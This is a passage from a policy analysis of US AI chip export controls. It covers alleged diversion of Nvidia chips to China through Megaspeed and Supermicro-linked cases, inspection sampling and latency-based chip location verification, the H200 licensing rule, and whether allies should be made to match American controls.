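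These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought and kept outside China while the headquarters requirement was in doubt. The number of chips these subsidiaries bought is unclear, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026).

Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the allegations on Epoch's list, and no court has decided either of them.

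### Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, accounts for about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, a figure Epoch quotes from Bloomberg's reporting. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia took inventory at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, most of them apparently from the powerful Blackwell generation.

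A gap in an inventory is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the chips went to China. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch acknowledges that Megaspeed may not have diverted any.

US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the company and interviewed its former chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia later defended the sales. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's checks had found no sign of diversion and no shareholders in China, but former US officials told the New York Times that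 Megaspeed's links to China should have ruled it out as a customer.

In November 2026 the US government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. On 23 November BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for license applications covering any item subject to the EAR. BIS cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. A risk is enough for a preventive measure, so the listing is not evidence of what happened to the 50,000 chips.

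Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible census could settle much of the matter if the firm starts from the suppliers' serial numbers and publishes a list of any processors it cannot find.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the police had investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive and released her because there was no basis for further prosecution. The police are still investigating the company. Malaysia is examining whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported imported hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Three governments are looking into Megaspeed, and none has yet charged it with diverting chips.

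### Supermicro in an American case and a Singaporean one

In the largest prosecution, US federal prosecutors announced in March 2026 the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, a US server maker. They accuse him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

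The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to the intermediary. According to Epoch's account of the indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that about a fifth of these, worth $510 million, reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that the intermediary had no capacity to store or use so many servers, and that most of its order went to China. Epoch's estimate assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion reached China. If prosecutors could prove only the $510 million, the number of chips on Epoch's list would fall sharply.

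Days after the arrest, senators wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for urgent action, including a pause on export licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The pause would have achieved little in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore at the time, because ordinary buyers there did not yet need licences.

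Smaller cases rest on firmer evidence. A plea deal supports Epoch's figure of 1,776 H100s for the Texas company Hao Global. In another case, the authorities stopped two alleged attempts to smuggle ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 separate H200s. Quantities this small would hardly matter to a large AI developer. The known cases that end in a conviction may be the ones small enough to prove.

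In Singapore, prosecutors charged three people on 27 February 2025 and have since added defendants. The police say they acted on an anonymous tip-off, without a request from any foreign government. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three officers of the Aperia group allegedly conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to deceive Dell, Supermicro and Asus by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Another defendant allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out.

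In March 2025 prosecutors valued the transactions at more than $390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. On 13 November 2026 they charged a fifth person, whose two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the 917 would contain 7,336 chips. The tip-off concerned servers that had gone to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown destination. The police have blocked the sale of a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars and seized another million from bank accounts. All the charges are still allegations.

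The defendants are accused of lying to their suppliers and of related offences such as money laundering, but not of breaking an export control. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, explains that this is because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but will act against companies that use fraud to get round them. Supermicro, whose co-founder is a defendant in the United States, is therefore among the alleged victims in Singapore.

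Other countries may not be able to copy this approach. In German law, for example, fraud requires a financial loss, and a supplier that was paid in full may not have suffered one. A German prosecutor would do better to rely on the export authorisation that EU law has required for AI chips since November 2025.

### No European name on the list

Epoch's list of cases names no European company, but this is weak evidence that no one has diverted chips through the EU. The list comes from US indictments and from reporters who concentrated on Asia, where most known routes run. Until November 2025, a distributor in Budapest could export many AI chips without a licence, so the authorities would have had no particular reason to record those exports. Servers moving between member states also don't go through customs, where someone might have noticed them.

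A smuggler who can buy chips in Singapore or Malaysia, close to China and among many other server resellers, has little reason to go through Europe. The stricter American rules for those countries could change that. If Malaysian buyers have to wait for a licence and German buyers do not, the German route becomes more attractive, and European authorities would have to look more carefully at new companies that place large orders.

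### A dozen officers and a sample of ten

BIS can monitor chips abroad through end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be and how the buyer is using them. It relies largely on its export control officers for these visits, but only about a dozen were posted abroad in 2024, and for a time a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. BIS reported a record of roughly 1,500 checks in fiscal year 2023, but these covered every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

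BIS's budget is small too. CNAS put it at $191 million in 2025, with about $55 million going to enforcement. The White House was then asking for $313 million for the following year. CNAS also estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press. The comparison is limited, since an enforcement budget does not have to match what criminals earn, but profits on that scale would easily cover a good lawyer and the setting up of another company.

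At eight to a server, Megaspeed's 136,000 processors would fill 17,000 servers. An inspector who needed one minute to find and read each server's serial number would take 283 hours, or about 35 working days, to check this one customer's servers.

Fortunately, the inspector does not have to read them all. Suppose that the supplier hands over a list of the serial numbers it has delivered, and that 37 per cent of the servers on it are missing, the same proportion as 50,000 out of 136,000. If the inspector picks ten numbers at random, the chance that all ten servers are there is only

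0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent.

Checking ten servers is thus enough to detect diversion on this scale, although the inspector must then find out whether the gap has an innocent explanation. For smaller losses, the sample must be larger. If an operator has sold 1 per cent of its servers, the inspector needs to sample about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing.

At a large data centre, a complete list from the supplier and permission to choose which servers to see would help more than extra inspectors. For small distributors, extra inspectors would help more, because someone has to visit each company, and it may have sold the servers or closed by the time an officer arrives. A check also shows only where a server was that day. Epoch quotes a report that a $120 million order, which a broker was arranging for a Chinese company, was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

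Suppliers can check for diversion themselves, since they know the serial numbers and their customers rely on them for repairs and software. The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit their customers in South-East Asia and verify that they still had the servers (cited in Fortune, 2025). However, a supplier that finds a missing server may lose a good customer and draw attention to its own sales. CNAS therefore proposed requiring exporters and resellers to notify BIS whenever a controlled AI chip crosses a border or changes owner. It also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on those for reporting securities fraud. The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip-off, which suggests that such rewards could be more effective than several additional officers.

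Trade statistics and company accounts are poor substitutes for inspections. Customs codes do not single out AI servers, and company accounts can mislead. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry gave an example in its *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025), which addressed the much-quoted figure that Singapore accounted for about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. That figure reflects where customers were billed, so it does not measure smuggling. Nvidia had stated that most of the goods went elsewhere, and a Singaporean minister later put the value of physical deliveries to Singapore at less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue.

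### What a willing government adds

A local government can find out before a sale whether a buyer is what it claims to be. It has the company register, tax returns and immigration records, and it can ask the electricity company about the buyer's power supply. H100 servers draw about 10 kilowatts each, so 1,000 of them need a connection of roughly 10 megawatts, before cooling. If the buyer has only an office and an ordinary power supply, it is not going to use the servers there. The intermediary in the American case against Supermicro's co-founder, as the indictment describes it, would have failed this check.

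Authorities in the host country can investigate diversion in ways that BIS cannot on its own. Customs officers can hold and open shipments, and a country that records the serial numbers of AI servers on arrival could also notice when one leaves. After the sale, police can search warehouses, question staff and trace payments through local banks, as they did in Singapore. BIS needs the host government's consent even to visit a company.

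Cooperation has to work in both directions. During its Megaspeed investigation, Singapore asked for information relating to Supermicro so it could compare the accounts it had received. Its home ministry complained on 12 November 2026 that the United States had provided little help, according to Garekar's *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (2026). The two governments agreed to keep talking. They are now working on a mechanism to help enforce the American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). If the mechanism gives Singapore the suppliers' delivery records, its police will be able to check them against the machines.

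A US ally may prefer not to investigate chip diversion closely. Data centres bring investment, construction work and tax revenue, and resellers pay rent and port fees even if their customers divert the chips. An investigation costs money and may reduce this trade, while the United States gets most of the benefit from limiting Chinese laboratories' computing power.

A government that finds diversion also produces evidence that its country is a diversion risk. Three days after Singapore charged its fifth defendant, BIS announced a licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries, citing diversion risk. There is no sign that the charges caused this, and BIS had plenty of other evidence. But officials in a neighbouring country could easily conclude that it is safer not to find any diverted servers. Washington could correct this incentive by treating prosecutions as a reason to ease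 access to chips, and it could say in advance how many inspections or cases it expects.

Concern for reputation, however, gives governments a reason to enforce the rules, particularly in small trading countries. Singapore's economy depends on the trust of foreign companies, and a minister told its parliament that keeping access to leading technology was in the national interest. Singapore began its investigation before the US government asked it to. Self-interest can therefore lead a government to enforce the rules, as long as it would lose more from a damaged reputation than from a smaller trade in servers.

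American companies have a conflict of interest too, as foreign governments do, because they earn far more from each server than a warehouse in Johor does. Nvidia found no sign of diversion at a customer that the Justice Department is now investigating. Whatever the outcome of that case, a seller's own assurance is a weak basis for deciding whether it may keep selling.

### Asking the chip where it is

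Location verification would, to a degree, show where a chip is without an inspector. CNAS recommended that chip designers provide it in software so that owners can prove a chip is not in China. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is random, and another machine cannot answer instead because it lacks the key.

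Light travels through an optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them on the way out and 5 on the way back:

5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres.

The result gives the chip's maximum distance but not its position. Cables take detours, and network equipment and the chip itself add delays, so a chip 300 kilometres away may appear to be up to 900 kilometres away. These errors can only overstate the distance, because a smuggler can slow the signal down but cannot make it travel faster than light. Forwarding the question from a computer in Malaysia to a chip in China does not help the smuggler, because the signal still has to make the whole journey. However, the limit of 200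 kilometres per millisecond assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals and satellite lasers travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious designer would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean a distance of up to 1,500 kilometres.

Timing a chip's replies to a server locates the chip precisely enough for South-East Asia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to make the round trip by fibre, and 17 at the speed of light. A chip in Johor can reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, but a chip in any Chinese city is too far away to reply that quickly.

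The method is harder to apply near the Chinese border. If a server in Almaty receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. That rules out Urumqi, which is about 860 kilometres away, but not the Chinese city of Yining, which is about 360 kilometres away. To rule out Yining, the operator would need a faster reply or a second server on the other side of the chip. The same problem arises in northern Vietnam.

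### What the signal cannot show

Location checks based on response delay do not reveal who is using a chip. The delay from an H100 in Frankfurt is the same whether the user is a German hospital or a customer in Shenzhen, and it does not change if a chip is sold across town in Kuala Lumpur. The checks would therefore help against re-export but not against the renting that BIS restricted in November 2026. A chip in China may also be legal, since BIS now approves some sales there, so the authorities would have to compare its serial number with the licences.

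Silence is harder to interpret than a slow reply. A chip may fail to answer because it has been smuggled, is broken, or sits in a data centre kept offline for security. If 1 per cent of 100,000 servers fell silent for harmless reasons, there would be 1,000 alarms, two thirds as many as BIS's record number of checks for all goods. Operators could explain many of them by e-mail, and the few officers could at least use the rest to decide where to go. Older chips would need an update, which smugglers will not install and other owners might not either. Someone who has a chip in hand may also try to extract the key, so the scheme depends on how well the hardware protects it.

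Nvidia has argued strongly against compulsory controls inside its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that hidden access or a remote off switch would create a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia had commercial reason to worry. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and had pointed to calls in Congress for tracking. European customers might ask similar questions about an American system that monitors their data centres.

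Most of this is an argument against remote shut-off. A location check does not need the power to disable a chip or read its data, and the trusted server measures only how long the chip takes to reply. Nvidia also weakened its own case in December 2025, when it confirmed that it had built optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. If the function is safe enough to offer to customers, the dispute is mainly about whether it should be compulsory and who receives the results. European governments could reduce the second concern by running the trusted servers themselves and telling Washington only which chips had failed the test. Still, any new function that answers outside messages adds some risk, and independent experts should test it before a government requires it.

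The Chip Security Act would make location verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties followed with a bill in the House. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on AI chips before they are exported. Exporters would also have to report any chip they learn has gone to the wrong place or user. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the measure, cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024. That is the middle of a range in CNAS's paper that begins at 10,000.

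The Megaspeed affair has improved the prospects for such laws. Reiners (2026) reports in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that three bills against China's use of American chips looked set to become part of the annual defence act, but names only the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. BIS could begin without Congress by making regular proof of location a condition of export licences, as CNAS suggested. That condition would now cover many buyers in Malaysia and Singapore. Most buyers in the EU need no licence, so requiring the same of data centres there would take a new BIS rule or a new law from Congress.

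## US chip sales to China and the restrictions asked of allies

Since the summer of 2026, a data centre in Hangzhou could hold both an H200 smuggled through Malaysia and an identical one that Nvidia sold there under a US licence. Washington asks its partners to help stop the smuggling, but it lets some Chinese companies buy the same chip. Critics see this as a contradiction. Whether they are right depends on which chips Washington lets China buy, and from whom.

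### From a ban to a licence

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sending the fastest AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial. The first rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. BIS ended these sales in October 2023 by switching to a limit based on total processing performance (TPP), which does not include connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Its TPP is only 2,368, but it fetches data from memory faster than an H100, which helps when it runs a trained AI model.

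In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, which stopped the sales. Three months later it let them resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. The EU and the United States published their joint statement on technology leakage ten days later, so the Commission already knew that Washington was allowing AI chip sales to China, though of chips weaker than the H100.

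Trump went further in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping. He said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, and that the US government would take 25 per cent. In mid-January 2026 his administration put this into effect with a licensing rule and an import duty.

### The rule of January 2026

BIS now reviews applications case by case if a chip is below two ceilings, one for TPP and one for memory bandwidth.

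| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Ceiling | 21,000 | 6,500 | |

The TPP ceiling is less than half a per cent above the MI325X, which BIS names as an example alongside the H200. BIS seems to have chosen the chips first and set the limits around them, since a study of how much computing power is dangerous would be unlikely to arrive at the same number. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia cannot use this route for a new model designed for China.

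Several conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order for use in the United States, and that chip factories will not divert capacity from American customers to make chips for China. The total TPP of a model's exports to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States since the model went on sale there. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it may send up to 500,000 to China.

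BIS requires a laboratory test for every shipment, but only of a sample of the chips. The test shows that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. BIS relies on the exporter's application for information about the buyer. In the application, the exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks.

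If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that nobody will share the parameters of models trained on the chips with users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from training a model on its H200s and publishing it for anyone to download, as Alibaba often does with its models. An American exporter would probably find it hard to verify compliance for long.

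Trump proclaimed the duty on 14 January under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The rate is 25 per cent on US imports of chips of this class. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), chips are exempt if they are for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and other domestic uses. The duty therefore falls mainly on chips that are imported into the United States and then re-exported.

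Because the case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, an H200 made in Taiwan must go through the United States to reach China and incur the duty on the way, about $7,500 at an assumed price of $30,000. Baker McKenzie read the rule and the duty together as carrying out Trump's December announcement. The detour probably has a legal reason. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for licence applications, but an import duty is, on its face, neither an export tax nor a licence fee. The Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 left the duty in place because it concerned tariffs under a different statute.

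### Washington approves and Beijing refuses

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that "very few" of the chips had gone to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

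China was now holding up the sales. Its state planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase and approved few. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August, citing the Financial Times, that the two companies had each received about 10,000 chips. Their US licences allowed up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted most of these to stay in Hong Kong. Later that month Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

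By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips went there under licence, it had already allowed their export to China. If the figure is also right, the 50 per cent cap would mean that Nvidia had shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

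On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, so most of the stock in Hong Kong was probably still unsold. The halt did not change the January rule, and Nvidia or AMD could apply for new licences.

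Chinese demand for Nvidia chips continues. A Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

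### One H200 from California, another from Frankfurt

Suppose Nvidia's dealer in California and a data-centre operator in Frankfurt with a spare chip each offer to sell an H200 to a cloud company in Hangzhou that BIS has approved as a customer. Both chips were made on the same production line in Taiwan.

The Californian chip enters the United States, where the importer pays the duty. A laboratory tests a sample from the shipment, the dealer submits its certifications, and BIS considers the application on its merits. BIS has approved this customer before, so it may well approve this application.

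The Frankfurt chip went straight from Taiwan to Germany, with no US duty and ordinarily no US licence. Selling it to Hangzhou is a re-export, for which BIS keeps the presumption of denial, even if the German company offers the same laboratory test and the same information about the customer. The company also needs a German authorisation, because the EU lists the chip, but getting one would not improve its chances with BIS. The same presumption would apply if TSMC shipped an H200 to Hangzhou directly from Taiwan.

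The rule does not obviously forbid the German company from sending its chip to California, paying the duty and exporting it from there. But the exporter has to document its American sales and show that the export will not harm American orders, which a reseller in Frankfurt can hardly do. In practice, only Nvidia, AMD and perhaps their largest partners can use this route.

The buyer's location also matters. If the Hangzhou company wanted the H200 for its own subsidiary in Frankfurt, BIS would presume denial, even for a shipment from California. Morgan Lewis gives the same example with a subsidiary in Singapore. A Chinese company may therefore receive a chip in China that it cannot have in Germany, where American officials could inspect it much more easily.

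Morgan Lewis explains the restrictions as a way to prevent evasion through third countries. Routing all sales through the United States does make enforcement simpler. As long as BIS grants no licences for re-exports, any H200 shipment from Malaysia to China is illegal, so a customs officer in Port Klang need not check a list of exceptions. But a company that applies for a licence is not evading anything, and of all the conditions, only the duty requires the chip to pass through the United States. A laboratory in Frankfurt could test the chip, and the questions about a customer in Hangzhou are the same whichever route it takes.

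### The charge of inconsistency

Critics say the United States asks its allies to deny AI chips to China because China's access to them is dangerous, but sells such chips to China itself. Since the chips are just as dangerous when an American company sells them, they conclude that the request to allies must serve something other than security, such as Nvidia's sales, the Treasury's revenue or American control of the market.

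One reply is that the argument misdescribes the danger. In the January rule, BIS says it wants to maintain American technological superiority and to prevent the buyer's country from overtaking the United States in computing power or chip supply. On this view, China may have some advanced chips as long as it has fewer and worse ones than the United States. The request to allies then makes sense, because a limit on China's supply works only if other countries don't add to that supply, and every H200 sent from Frankfurt would be in addition to the 50 per cent the United States allows.

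This removes the contradiction, but the allies are now being asked to protect a quota that Washington sets and only exporters in the United States may fill, rather than to help keep a dangerous technology out of China. The reply also fits poorly with the original reasons for the controls, because a weapons laboratory needs thousands of chips at most and gains as much from them whether or not American companies own twice as many.

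The allowance is also generous. If all ten companies held licences for 100,000 H200s, they could buy a million, more than the equivalent of 660,000 H100s that Epoch estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Deliveries stayed far below a million, mainly because Beijing held them back.

### Licensed sales and leaks

A better reply is that supervised sales differ from smuggling. A smuggler will sell to anyone who pays, including a military institute on the Entity List, whereas a licensed exporter has to name its customer and exclude military users. Similarly, a pharmacist who sells opioids on prescription can consistently expect the police to stop street dealers.

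The strength of this reply depends on the supervision. BIS promises to confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but its officials need Beijing's consent to inspect a data centre in Hangzhou. They can refuse further licences if they learn of a breach, which is a real sanction, but much of their information comes from the buyer.

The customers BIS has approved also raise doubts. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, a description the company disputes. In July 2026 Reuters reported that BIS had approved sales of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to a unit of ZTE, the telecoms equipment maker that pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiring to illegally ship American goods to Iran. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed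 up the H200 approvals. None of this proves that a chip reached the Chinese army, but it is hard to reconcile with careful licensing.

Licensed sales have not ended smuggling either. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price of a year earlier. Beijing kept most of the licensed chips out of the market, so this is not a fair test of whether licensed sales can undercut smugglers. But the higher price gives smugglers a stronger incentive to get past an ally's customs officers than they had before the United States began to allow sales.

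Even perfect supervision would not explain why BIS treats a seller in Frankfurt differently from one in California. If the checks on the Hangzhou buyer are good enough for the Californian seller, they should be good enough for a German seller who submits the same documents.

### The newest chips and the turn of November 2026

The charge is much weaker for Nvidia's newer generations. The B200 exceeds both ceilings, and BIS still presumes denial of licences to ship it to China from any country. When Washington asks Malaysia or Germany to keep Blackwell chips from China, it is therefore asking them to do what it already does itself. The H200 has 44 per cent of the B200's TPP and about 11 per cent of Rubin's, so Chinese buyers will fall further behind each year unless BIS raises the ceilings.

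At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, asked why BIS's May 2026 guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, which Huizenga called unacceptable.

US policy did become stricter in November 2026, as its defenders can also point out, but the additional burden fell on the allies' businesses. The new rule restricts what foreign data centres may do for Chinese customers and does not affect direct sales from the United States. A German cloud company now needs a US licence to rent 758 H200s to the company in Hangzhou, which may itself hold a US licence to own 100,000. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, so it could approve both.

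Nvidia's halt is also weak evidence of a policy change, because the company gave no reason for it. It came a week after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggested that Washington might now harden its position. That is possible, but allies have to judge the current rules.

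### Whether selling can serve security

Huang's case for selling to China was partly strategic. He called it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips and software remain dependent on American technology and give less money to Huawei. Beijing's conduct lends this some support, since leaving 600,000 useful processors in a warehouse suggests that it saw a risk in buying them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than rely on Nvidia's better ones.

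A policy that earns money can therefore also have a security purpose. But an H200 exported from Frankfurt would make the Hangzhou company just as dependent on Nvidia and take just as much business from Huawei. The security argument is a reason to sell the chip, but not a reason to let only exporters in the United States apply to sell it.

So the critics' conclusion is too broad. Security is enough to explain why Washington wants allies to withhold Blackwell and Rubin chips and to stop all smuggling. But the duty and Washington's wish to control a single sales channel better explain why it refuses to let allies sell H200s openly to approved customers.

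Diplomacy with China is another motive, largely separate from commerce and security. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Trump had turned export controls "into a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China". He noted that, as of July 2026, BIS had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters reported that officials had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. If Meeks is right, Washington wants its allies to maintain restrictions that it changes itself when talks with Beijing require it.

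### What is left of an ally's reasons

Allowing H200 sales to China does not affect the reasons to comply that depend on American power. The Frankfurt company still risks fines and the loss of its suppliers if it ships without a licence, and its government still wants access to the next generation of chips.

The reasons that rest on conviction have weakened more. A licensing official in Budapest who receives an application to export H200s to Hangzhou can no longer treat the American position as evidence that any such sale is too dangerous, because the exporter can point out that BIS has approved the same buyer. The official may still refuse because of the intended use or the risk of diversion, but must justify the refusal with Hungarian or European information. Reiners observes that European governments do not share the US government's interest in holding back China's AI sector, and that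 the EU benefits from Chinese competition with the leading American laboratories.

The January rule also protects European buyers less than American ones. Nvidia must certify that its sales to China delay no order for use in the United States, but the rule allows them to delay European orders. The H200s in Hong Kong would be enough to fill six of the seven gigafactories for which the Commission has invited bids, at 100,000 chips each. European builders may prefer newer models, so this does not show that any of them were unable to get chips. But a government that has promised to guard American chips might reasonably expect its buyers to be supplied before China's.

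Refusing to resell H200s costs European companies little, because few were ever in that business. The cost could be much higher where the US wants restrictions on European products. Reiners expects Beijing would retaliate against the Netherlands if Washington forced ASML to stop servicing its machines in China. Dutch ministers would find a servicing ban harder to defend to voters while the US Treasury collects a duty on AI chips bound for China.

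US policy also changes quickly. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington stopped H20 sales to China, allowed them again and then opened the way for sales of a far more powerful chip. EU legislation can take years, so if the EU wrote current US policy into law, that policy would probably change before the law applied.

Whatever chips the US sells to China, an ally can still have its own good reasons to act against diversion. A buyer who lies about where a server is going deceives the ally's companies and officials, and a smuggled chip reaches its user without any check. These reasons apply equally to hidden shipments of H200s and B200s, but not to an operator in Frankfurt who declares the sale, names the customer and asks for permission.

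## Whether controls between allies should be agreed or imposed

On 30 November 2026, after a meeting of EU trade ministers, Trade Commissioner Šefčovič said that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed". Eight days later Mike Rogers, who chairs the Armed Services Committee of the US House of Representatives, published the text of the annual defence bill. One of its three measures on chips, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their machines.

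### What Dutch machines have to do with AI chips

A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC needs to produce the H100. ASML has never shipped one to China, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Chinese factories use ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. The best of these are immersion machines, which sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC can produce Huawei's Ascend AI chips on these immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times, though more slowly and with more defects than TSMC.

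More immersion machines therefore let China make more of its own AI chips, and the more it makes, the less it matters whether Nvidia's chips reach it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that without such tools "China can't make their own chips". That is too strong, because China already has a large stock of these machines and makes some simpler tools itself, but its factories do depend on foreign suppliers for the hardest steps.

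Europe has bargaining power that Malaysia and most other signatories of trade deals lack, because it supplies the machines needed to make advanced AI chips as well as buying the chips. ASML makes these machines, and two of its key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

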